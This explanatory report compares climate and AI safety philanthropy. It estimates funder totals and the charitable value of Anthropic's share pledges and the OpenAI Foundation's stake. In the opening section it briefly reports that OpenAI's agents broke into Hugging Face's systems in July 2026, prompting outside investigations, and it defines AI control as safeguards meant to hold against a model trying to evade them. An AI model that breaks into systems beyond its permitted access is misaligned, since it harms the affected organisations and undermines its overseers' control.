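# Will AI-derived wealth close the gap between AI safety and climate philanthropy?

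## How large is the gap between climate and AI safety giving today?

AI safety work aims to prevent severe or catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and climate change mitigation aims to cut the greenhouse-gas emissions that warm the planet. Foundations and private donors fund much of the work in both fields, but they give far more to climate. They gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to climate in 2024, while the main AI safety funders together gave a little under $0.6 billion in 2025. AI safety giving is growing very quickly, and the wealth building up around AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI could push it much higher. Whether it could ever match climate giving depends first on the size of the current gap, which varies a lot depending on what one counts.

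### What counts as AI safety and as climate giving

AI safety funders worry that an AI system might help someone build a dangerous pathogen or break into critical computer networks, or might act on goals that its makers can no longer correct. Some grants pay for technical research, such as work on AI control at Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory. AI control means safety measures that should still hold if a model actively tries to get around them. Other grants pay for governance work, including policy research and public data of the kind that the research group Epoch AI publishes on how fast AI systems improve. Grants also fund courses and fellowships that bring people into the field. The field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), describes grants of all these kinds in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

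AI safety giving has no clear boundary. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, runs a programme called AI resilience that covers biological defence, cyber defence and AI's effects on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. Much of this work falls outside AI safety in the strict sense.

Climate mitigation has a more settled definition, largely because the ClimateWorks Foundation, a San Francisco nonprofit that advises climate donors, has published a count of giving since 2020. *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) lists all of its grant categories, which include clean electricity, transport, buildings, industry, forests, farming and carbon removal, as well as litigation, diplomacy and campaigns to win public support. ClimateWorks separately counts giving for adaptation, the work of coping with heat, floods and droughts. Foundations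 gave at least $600 million for adaptation in 2023, and *Global philanthropic funding for climate adaptation more than doubles to $870m* (Holder) reported a later record. Counting adaptation as climate giving would widen the gap by less than $1 billion.

This comparison leaves out government and corporate spending on both problems, partly because including it would mostly measure the size of the energy industry and reveal very little about what donors choose. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026) puts global investment in clean energy at $2.2 trillion in 2025, which is more than a hundred times the highest estimate of climate philanthropy. Investors put up most of that money in the hope of a return. On the AI side, laboratories employ their own safety researchers, governments run safety institutes, and the chipmaker Nvidia has promised British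 research computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

There is also an argument that philanthropy does work that other funding does badly. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, argues that governments move too slowly to build safeguards for AI and that nobody should want the labs to regulate themselves. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports his argument and gives a good example. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient had given $36 million the previous November. Berger runs the field's biggest funder, so he has an interest in the argument, but it explains why people on both sides of the AI debate watch the philanthropic total so closely.

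### The climate total

The latest estimate, from ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), is that foundations and individuals gave $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, or about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide. Foundations gave about $6 billion of that, according to ClimateWorks' chief executive, Helen Mountford, in a conversation published by the Packard Foundation.

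The range is wide because individual giving is hard to track. Foundations file tax forms and publish grant lists, and more than 90 of the leading climate foundations also contributed data to the previous edition. Individual donors have no comparable public records, so ClimateWorks starts from market research. Two firms, Barton Consulting and Wealth-X, estimated individual climate giving in 2023 at a midpoint of roughly $10.5 billion, excluding very large gifts, which they estimated at $215 million to $1.9 billion. ClimateWorks ran further checks and settled on $5 billion to $11 billion with the large gifts included, as Esmaeili and colleagues explain in their annex.

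Foundations gave $6 billion of the 2024 total for climate philanthropy, which leaves $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion from individuals. The figure for individuals, about half to two thirds of the total, is an informed guess and much less certain than the foundation figure.

The 2.1% seems to correspond to the top of ClimateWorks' range, unless world giving fell sharply in 2024. Esmaeili and colleagues put all giving worldwide at $885 billion in 2023. $18.4 billion is 2.1% of that total, but $11.7 billion is only 1.3%. AI safety giving in 2025 was about 0.06% of the same $885 billion.

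One accounting rule matters a good deal for what follows. ClimateWorks tries to count money in the year when it reaches the field. If a donor announces $50 million and pays it out over ten years, ClimateWorks enters $5 million a year, and it enters nothing at all until payments begin. (Where it does not know how long a grant runs, it assumes one year.)

### The AI safety total

AI safety has no estimate of quite this kind. The closest is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated list of funders, with the latest edition dated 1 November 2026. Manifund, a small nonprofit platform for public grantmaking, is itself on the list. It gives a 2025 figure and an expected 2026 figure for each funder, and describes many of these figures as best guesses. The totals in the bottom row are simple sums.

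| Funder | What it is | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit shareholder in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
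| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's fund, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled grant round | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | 10 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
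| Manifund | Public grantmaking platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the 2025 total, and nearly all of its money comes from one couple, Moskovitz (a co-founder of Facebook) and Tuna. Its share is smaller in the 2026 column, but still more than half.

Some money appears in the table twice, as Manifund acknowledges. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, which may also be counted in Coefficient's $1 billion. Removing Lightcone, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund entirely, along with Moskovitz's $29 million, would lower the 2026 total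 by only $97 million, or about 5%.

Coefficient's row affects the total far more. For 2025, Manifund adds up two of Coefficient's public grant lists: $324 million from a fund devoted to AI and $85 million from one that covers global catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient itself reports committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. Using that figure instead of the combined $409 million lowers the 2025 total to $508 million, so "about half a billion" seems a fair description either way.

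The $1 billion for 2026 is probably all for AI safety, though the sources differ on what it covers. Manifund's notes on Coefficient describe it as an allocation to catastrophic risks, a heading under which Coefficient also funds biosecurity. A hiring notice from the spring (Coefficient Giving, 2026) likewise lists "around $1 billion" for AI safety and catastrophic biological risk together. But Manifund took its figure from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026), a post by a senior member of Coefficient's staff, who expected about $1 billion from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation alone, all of it for AI. By September, Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which counts biosecurity separately, at more than $150 million so far that year. If $150 million of the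 billion were for biosecurity, the 2026 total would still be $1.7 billion.

Timing is a bigger problem than scope. Coefficient reports commitments, while ClimateWorks tries to count annual payments. Many of Coefficient's recent grants are very large and spread over several years, such as more than $70 million to Redwood Research over two years and $68 million to Epoch AI over three. Under ClimateWorks' rule, those would count as about $35 million and $23 million a year. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, and grantees are unlikely to spend all of that before January.

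Berger expects Coefficient to give away $2 billion this year across all causes, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW. That leaves about $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else, which is less than the over $1 billion for AI plus $150 million for biosecurity. The figures are compatible only if some of the committed money goes out in later years or the two totals are counted differently.

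Nobody outside Coefficient can say how large the correction should be. As a rough illustration, if every AI grant it made in 2025 and 2026 were paid in equal halves over two years, it would pay out about $675 million in 2026, and all thirteen funders together would total about $1.5 billion.

Several other entries for 2026 are closer to ambitions than to accounts:

- Longview's $200 million comes from recruitment material that it has since taken down. In July the *AI safety funder bulletin* had $350 million in the same row.
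- The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. It starts from a little over $130 million in AI resilience grants that the foundation was finalising in June and had still not listed by November.
- Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million, and its interests include animal welfare.

Together these make up $550 million, or 30% of the 2026 total.

The table also undercounts some giving. Astralis has no figure for 2025, although it raised and paid out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months. The Future of Life Institute, which gave $7 million in 2025, is missing. Muehlhauser mentions dozens of other funders whom Coefficient advises, some with billions to give, and a donor who makes grants quietly on that advice would not appear in any row. Manifund's Trace database tracks more than 800 funders of AI safety. Most of them are presumably small, but the table has only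 thirteen rows and clearly omits some funders.

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a much lower 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion for a model of future funding, restricted to narrowly defined AI safety. That is less than the $351 million that Coefficient alone committed that year. The baseline can be right only if it spreads multi-year grants over their full length, excludes much of what Coefficient counts as AI safety, or both. Either choice is defensible, but the narrow definition seems rather strict for a comparison with climate, since ClimateWorks' own categories include public campaigns, sustainable finance and general climate research.

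### How many times larger is climate giving?

The ratio runs from about 3 to over 80, depending on which totals one divides.

| AI safety total | All climate giving, $11.7–18.4 billion | Climate foundations only, $6 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chuzeville's baseline for 2025, $0.22 billion | 53–84 to 1 | 27 to 1 |
| Manifund's rows for 2025, $0.57 billion | 21–33 to 1 | 11 to 1 |
| Manifund's rows for 2026, $1.85 billion | 6–10 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

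Based on what donors have actually given, the best single estimate of the ratio of climate to AI safety giving is probably 21–33 to 1. Foundations gave $840 million to clean electricity alone in 2024, according to Menon and Dooley, which is 1.5 times what all thirteen AI safety funders gave to their whole field in 2025. The 2026 ratio of 6–10 to 1 depends on plans that may be delayed. If Coefficient's grants were spread over two years, as in the illustration above, it would be 8–12 to 1.

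The $6 billion in the foundation column is arguably a better comparison for AI safety giving than the full climate total, because both it and Manifund's list cover organised funders with staff and grant records. The full climate total also includes billions of dollars from individual donors, and Manifund's list has no matching estimate for AI safety. However, Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which are on Manifund's list, mostly direct the money of rich individuals, and ClimateWorks would count some of those gifts as individual giving. The ratio of 3 to 1 therefore somewhat understates the gap.

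All of these ratios also compare climate giving in 2024 with AI safety giving in a later year. ClimateWorks has no full total for 2025 yet, though early signs suggest that climate giving held steady or grew. The mismatch matters because AI safety giving is growing so fast. Only a partial AI safety total is possible for 2024. Coefficient committed $168 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million, and Longview directed under $30 million (its giving more than doubled to just over $60 million in 2025). Together, that is at most about $245 million. Climate donors gave roughly 50 to 75 times as much in the same year, though the ratio would be somewhat lower if the total included AI safety funders with no 2024 figure.

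Coefficient Giving's own comparison suggests a smaller gap. In October 2025 it put climate mitigation philanthropy at about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which it estimated was around 20 times what philanthropy gave to AI safety and security in 2024. The article does not give a dollar figure for AI safety, but the ratio implies $450 million to $750 million. That is two or three times the partial total above, and Coefficient's $168 million of commitments could plausibly fit within a total that large only if other funders gave much more than they published. Perhaps Coefficient counted a wider field, or knew of private grants through the donors it advises. There is little reason to suspect that it slanted the estimate, because a larger ratio would have better supported its case to new donors that AI safety is underfunded. The ratio is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

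AI safety is a much larger cause than it used to be. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports evidence-minded giving, estimated total spending in the field at about $9 million in 2017, less than BlueDot Impact now expects to give in small grants each year.

Ratios can make the gap look smaller than it is, because they fall quickly when a small number doubles. If every 2026 giving plan is carried out, climate donors will still give about $10 billion to $16.5 billion a year more than AI safety donors. Climate foundations alone will give around $4 billion a year more. One enormous gift would not close the gap for long, because new AI safety donors would have to cover the difference every year.

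## How much charitable money could come from Anthropic?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, is the most likely source of those new donors. It listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, and three large blocks of its shares could go to charity or other public purposes. Anthropic has put one block into its own fund. Employees have pledged another, and the company has promised to match their gifts with more shares. The largest block belongs to the seven founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings.

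Together the blocks total about 3 billion shares, worth roughly $250 billion at the listing price and $375 billion on 4 December. Almost all of this is paper wealth, because the owners have not sold their shares and in most cases are not yet allowed to. Some of the commitments are also much firmer than others.

### The listing and the share price

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 range it had marketed to investors. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). That valuation is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares that Anthropic is due to issue later, such as stock that employees have not yet earned. The banks running the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5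 billion, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026).

Very little of that money can go to charity. Anthropic sold 98% of the shares and received about $91.6 billion to fund its business, while existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares, worth just under $2 billion. The listing matters for philanthropy mainly because it puts a public price on the shares that existing shareholders still hold and will eventually let them sell.

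Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they first fell below the offer price on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day. On 4 December they closed at a new high of $126.00, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). Each $1 on the share price adds about $3 billion to the three blocks, which is more than the main AI safety funders expect to give in all of 2026. The blocks gained more than $150 billion between the November low and the 4 December close.

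Anthropic was worth about $2.3 trillion on 4 December, based on a share price of $126 and a fully diluted count of about 18 billion shares (16.9 billion in June, plus the new shares in the offering). That is up from $1.5 trillion, in line with the 52% rise in the share price. The German report gives a lower value, about $1.66 trillion, because it counts only about 13.2 billion shares. Estimates of the charitable blocks that take a percentage of this lower figure will be more than a quarter too small.

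Estimates of Anthropic's philanthropy also go out of date quickly because its share price has risen so fast. Private investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 a share in March 2025, $14.10 that September, $25.91 in February 2026 and $58.90 in May, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* (2026). Updating a February estimate to the 4 December price would mean multiplying it by almost five, even if no pledges had changed.

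### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 and gave it 846.8 million shares, 5% of the fully diluted share count on 30 June. Those shares were worth $70 billion at the offer price and $107 billion on 4 December.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* contrasts this structure with that of an ordinary American charity, registered under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Anthropic says it chose the structure for flexibility. In its announcement, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, it gives "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations" as examples of what the fund might do. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political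 giving.

This flexibility makes the commitment weaker. A charity's assets are legally bound to charitable purposes, and US law requires private foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year. Calling a company-owned LLC a public benefit fund does not subject it to either rule. Until the fund sells its shares or gives them away, Anthropic in effect owns part of itself. Still, the company described the transfer in its S-1, the prospectus it filed with US regulators before listing, so it could hardly take the shares back without the public noticing.

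As the owner, Anthropic controls the fund, and control of Anthropic is itself complicated. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sets out the share classes:

- The public buys Class A shares, which carry ordinary votes and a claim on the company's value.
- The fund holds Class N shares, which have the same economic value but no vote. They turn into Class A shares when the fund sells them.
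- A single Class F share gives the founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.
- Class T shares let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to protect its mission, choose directors who will together form a majority of the board.

The Trust therefore has formal power over the board that oversees the fund. But thezvi expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, because they can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. If that is right, the founders will strongly influence what the fund does as long as enough of them stay. Anthropic has not said who will choose the grants, or whether anyone outside the company could block a change in the fund's purpose.

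The fund may also receive more shares, because the board can add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. Anthropic had not disclosed that baseline in October, but TechCrunch later reported that it was the $83 offer price, which puts the first trigger at $124.50. The shares closed above that level on 4 December, their eleventh day of trading.

The fund may not have received anything extra, because the additions are at the board's discretion and Anthropic has not said how it will measure its value. One day's closing price might not count. An extra 2% would be about 340 million shares, worth $43 billion at $126 a share. That is more than twice what climate donors worldwide gave in 2024, even by ClimateWorks' highest estimate.

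If the board made every addition, the fund's value would grow much faster than the share price. Suppose the price doubled from $83 to $166 and the board counted this as two 50% steps, each measured from $83. The fund would then hold about 1.5 billion shares instead of 847 million, and its value would rise from $70 billion to about $253 billion. If each step is instead measured from the previous one, the second addition would not come until the price reached $186.75. Anthropic has not said which method it will use or whether the fund's stake has a ceiling. Each addition would dilute the other shareholders once the fund sold the shares, which gives the board a reason to limit additions.

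Anthropic has promised more details on the fund's governance, structure and valuation thresholds "in the coming months", along with a public-benefit report on progress towards its mission, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The company has given no timetable for spending the money.

### Employees' pledges and the company match

Under Anthropic's equity match, employees can pledge some of their shares to charities of their choice, and the company adds shares of its own when they donate. About half of the staff take part, and Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

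The terms of Anthropic's donation match depend on when someone joined. Early employees could pledge up to half of their stock grant, and Anthropic would add three shares for every one they gave. For anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024, Anthropic adds only one share for each share given. By early 2025, it was offering new staff this match on no more than a quarter of their grant.

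Matched donations from an early employee's stock grant could give charities four times as much as those from a newer employee's grant of the same size. An early employee with a $10 million grant could give $5 million, Anthropic would add $15 million, and charities would receive $20 million. A newer employee with the same grant could give $2.5 million with a match, and charities would receive $5 million. Both employees must own the shares outright before donating them, which usually means working at the company until the shares vest.

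In the S-1, Anthropic disclosed that it had set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, as UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* notes in its summary of TechCrunch's reporting. TechCrunch estimated from this that employees had pledged about $23 billion of their own stock. The estimate works if about 84% of the matching shares are for early staff. Dividing those shares by three, and leaving the rest as they are, gives the number that employees must have pledged:

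| Group | Match | Matching shares, million | Implied pledged shares, million | Pledged and matching shares at $95, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early staff | 3 to 1 | 462 | 154 | 59 |
| Newer staff | 1 to 1 | 88 | 88 | 17 |
| Total | | 550 | 242 | 75 |

(The last column does not add exactly because of rounding. TechCrunch puts the company's part at $53 billion and not $52 billion, presumably because the reserve is slightly larger than 550 million shares.)

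The amount employees have pledged depends quite a bit on the split between early and newer staff. If every matching share were for early staff, employees would have pledged only 183 million shares, worth $17 billion at $95. In the table, people who received their offers before mid-May 2024 account for more than three quarters of the money once the match is included, and they are presumably a small minority of the workforce because it has grown so fast.

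Employees already donated some of their shares in August, and Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense in the third quarter for its match. It paid the match in October with about 28 million Class N shares, and Protos used these figures to calculate that the board had valued the stock at around $71 a share. Employees must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on the mix of early and newer staff. At that valuation, the August gifts and the match were worth between $2.7 billion and $4 billion in total, at least four times what the main AI safety funders gave in 2025. However, this total includes gifts to every kind of cause, and an unknown part probably went into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which donors can recommend grants years later.

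The expense was also large for the company. *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion, so one month's donations cost Anthropic the equivalent of 12% of its quarterly revenue. If those 28 million shares came out of the 550 million, Anthropic would have met about 5% of its matching promises by October. It would still have to record about $50 billion in expenses at $95 a share, or $66 billion at $126. Anthropic pays in stock, so the matches use no cash, but they reduce its reported profit and dilute its shareholders.

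The $23 billion estimate could easily be too high, since it assumes that employees give everything they have pledged. Some might leave, change their minds or decide they need the money. The match gives them a good reason to follow through, because charities lose $4 million if an early employee withholds $1 million. Pledging also gives employees a little power, because they receive Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged. These shares have no economic value but carry votes on certain special matters.

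The estimate could also be too low. It leaves out pledges made after 30 September, and Anthropic is still hiring. But new staff join on the less generous terms, so their pledges would add much less to the match than early employees' did.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that all of them had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). More recent accounts describe the pledge as 80% of their Anthropic shares. The difference is probably small for people whose wealth is mostly in those shares.

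The pledge was worth $112 billion at the offer price, or about 1.35 billion shares, according to an Associated Press article carried by KSL. It is the largest of the three blocks and was worth $170 billion on 4 December. If the founders hold equal stakes, each owned about $20 billion of stock at the offer price and would keep about $4 billion after giving away the rest.

In the S-1, Anthropic describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. A donor can make such a pledge firm by moving shares into a foundation or a donor-advised fund, because completed gifts to either are generally irrevocable.

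The founders' gifts do not qualify for the equity match. The reserve of 550 million shares is consistent with this, since it could not match 1.35 billion shares even at one to one. Each dollar a founder gives therefore provides charities with one dollar, compared with two or four dollars for each dollar an employee gives.

The record of other technology fortunes suggests the founders may not follow through. Fore notes the criticism that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have yet to do so. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects donors with AI wealth to act more urgently than earlier donors, because they see both extreme danger and great promise in the technology.

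This pledge seems more credible than most, partly because the founders made it jointly and well before the listing. Amodei has also written that wealthy people have an obligation to help address concentrated wealth, and according to Kaplan, the two were already discussing which causes could do the most good when they were doctoral students. None of this binds the founders, and they will probably give somewhat less than they pledged. Even half of the pledge would be worth $56 billion at the offer price.

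The pledge is also a smaller share of the company's value than many people expected. The $112 billion is 80% of the founders' $140 billion in holdings, which are about 9% of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Earlier estimates of Anthropic's philanthropy were based on the founders holding 12% to 18%. In January, for example, Forbes was still using a valuation of $183 billion and put each founder's fortune at about $3.7 billion, which is 2% each, or 14% for all seven. At the listing valuation, holdings of 12% to 18% would have produced a pledge of $144 billion to $216 billion.

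Dilution probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic issued new shares in two large funding rounds in 2026 and again in the listing, and each issue reduced the founders' percentage. Some founders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, also sold stock in April, when Anthropic arranged for investors to buy existing shares at $25.91. The founders may also have given shares to charity, which the 9% would leave out. Some of the earlier estimates may have been wrong too, since Anthropic was private and outsiders had to guess who owned what.

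The pledge is worth far more than at the start of the year, despite the smaller percentage. Based on Forbes' January figures, 80% of the founders' combined wealth was about $21 billion.

### What the $156 billion estimate includes

On the day the shares began trading, TechCrunch estimated that Anthropic's charitable commitments could be worth about $156 billion. This widely circulated figure covers the Public Benefit Fund, the employees' pledged shares and the company match, valued at about $95 a share, but leaves out the founders. The table shows the value of each part at the offer price, the price TechCrunch used and the closing price on 4 December.

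| Source of shares | Shares, million | At $83, $ billion | At $95, $ billion | At $126, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 70 | 80 | 107 |
| Employees' pledged shares | 242 | 20 | 23 | 30 |
| Company match | 550 | 46 | 52 | 69 |
| TechCrunch's total | 1,639 | 136 | 156 | 206 |
| Founders' 80% pledge | 1,349 | 112 | 128 | 170 |
| Total with founders | 2,988 | 248 | 284 | 377 |

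(Some totals differ slightly from the sum of the rows because of rounding. The last column includes no extra shares for the fund.)

TechCrunch probably left the founders out because nobody has set aside any of their shares. The founders have only stated an intention to give, which they may withdraw, whereas Anthropic has transferred shares to the fund and reserved shares for the match. That makes the exclusion reasonable, but it can also make the $156 billion look more certain than it is. Slightly more than half of it belongs to an Anthropic subsidiary, which may spend it on things not usually considered charity, such as payments to workers who lose their jobs to AI. The other $75 billion depends on employees keeping their promises.

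In October, Anthropic announced that roughly 20% of its shares would go to public purposes, counting the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme. The shares in the table come to 17.6% of the fully diluted share count in June. Anthropic may have rounded up or allowed for pledges that employees had not yet made.

Canelakes compares TechCrunch's figure with the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. At the 23 November price, the same shares were worth $144 billion, nearly a quarter of that total. The comparison conveys the scale, but $617 billion is one year's giving, while the Anthropic shares are a stock of wealth that could take decades to spend. The gap of $10 billion to $16.5 billion between climate and AI safety giving is also an annual figure. A pool of $156 billion could cover that gap for roughly 9 to 16 years if every dollar went to AI safety and the shares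 kept their value, but neither condition is likely to hold.

A cautious estimate might count only the employees' pledges and the match, which come to $58 billion at the lowest share price since the listing. Counting everything at the 4 December price, plus the first extra 2% for the fund, gives about $420 billion. The share price explains some of that range, but the founders' choices matter more. The founders own the largest block of shares and hold the most votes in the company that controls the fund. Their block and the fund's make up nearly three quarters of all the shares in the table.

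## How much could the OpenAI Foundation give?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns roughly $275 billion of the company's shares. Each of the three blocks of Anthropic shares is worth less, and the foundation's shares already belong to a charity. If the foundation gave away 5% of their value each year, the minimum for most large American foundations, it would grant about $14 billion, more than ClimateWorks' lower estimate for all climate mitigation giving in 2024.

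The foundation does not have to give at that rate, and so far it has given far less. It approved about $1 billion of grants between the spring and early December 2026, less than 0.4% of the value of its shares. Only part of that money is for AI safety.

### The recapitalization

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and the nonprofit then did much less. The nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). By 2024 it had total assets of just $14.7 million, according to Grantable, a database of grantmakers' tax filings.

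Those figures left out the most valuable thing the nonprofit had, which was control of the for-profit business. In the recapitalization, which OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit kept that control and also received about 26% of the company. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put the value of the stake at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for OpenAI as a whole. (Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the company and the foundation.)

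The nonprofit also took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. Unlike a conventional company, it must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

The foundation's power over OpenAI comes from governance rights that it kept under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, reached after nearly a year of talks. Its 26% stake alone would not normally be enough to control the company.

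The foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. Taylor did not give the milestone or the number of shares in his announcement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares, presumably the rights tied to this milestone.

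### What the stake is worth

The $167 billion total comes from the foundation's tax filing for 2025, which The New York Times obtained. That total makes the foundation the richest charity in the United States, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the filing, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

That figure is almost a year old, and OpenAI's valuation has more than doubled since the recapitalization. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. In September it hoped to raise another $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, but in November it had to accept $1.25 trillion. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, puts the amount raised at $15 billion, while Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026) puts it at $11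 billion. Denar's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари* describes OpenAI as still working on a $20 billion round at the same valuation, so it may be taking the money in stages.

Taking 26% of each new valuation overstates the foundation's stake, because its percentage falls when OpenAI sells new shares. The headline valuation normally includes the cash that investors have just put in. If the $852 billion valuation in March included the $122 billion of new money, the new investors received about 14% of the company and the foundation's share fell from 26% to about 22%. The last column of the table corrects for this in each round.

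| Date | OpenAI's valuation, $ billion | 26% of the valuation, $ billion | Stake after new shares, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 500 | 130 | 130 |
| March 2026 | 852 | 222 | 190 |
| September 2026 (sought) | 1,400 | 364 | 305 |
| November 2026 | 1,250 | 325 | 275 |

(The September row assumes that OpenAI would have raised $30 billion, and the November row that it raised $15 billion. Using $11 billion or $20 billion for November changes the result by only about $1 billion.)

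The true figure may be slightly below $275 billion, because the table leaves out shares that OpenAI gives to its staff. That stock cost OpenAI $2.6 billion in the third quarter, a tiny fraction of the company's value. The foundation's rights to extra shares would raise the total. If their value has only kept pace with the share price since December 2025, they are worth about $50 billion, which would bring the total to around $325 billion. They could be worth much more, because a right that depends on a milestone usually gains value faster than the shares do as the milestone gets closer.

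These numbers are less reliable than the Anthropic ones because OpenAI has no public share price, so its valuation depends on occasional deals with private investors. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027, after an earlier delay, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). The foundation can't sell shares on a public market until the company lists.

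The valuation could also fall a long way before the listing. OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the third quarter, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion. Denar reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year. A company that spends at this rate will probably have to keep raising money, and each round will reduce the foundation's percentage stake a little further.

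### Promises and grants so far

When OpenAI announced the recapitalization, it said the foundation would commit $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases. It gave no deadline and did not say how the foundation would divide the money between the two. The commitment was 19% of the foundation's stake at the time and is about 9% now. Spread over ten years, it would come to $2.5 billion a year.

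In March 2026, the foundation made a second, more specific promise. It said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The two promises overlap because spending on diseases and AI resilience also counts towards the $25 billion.

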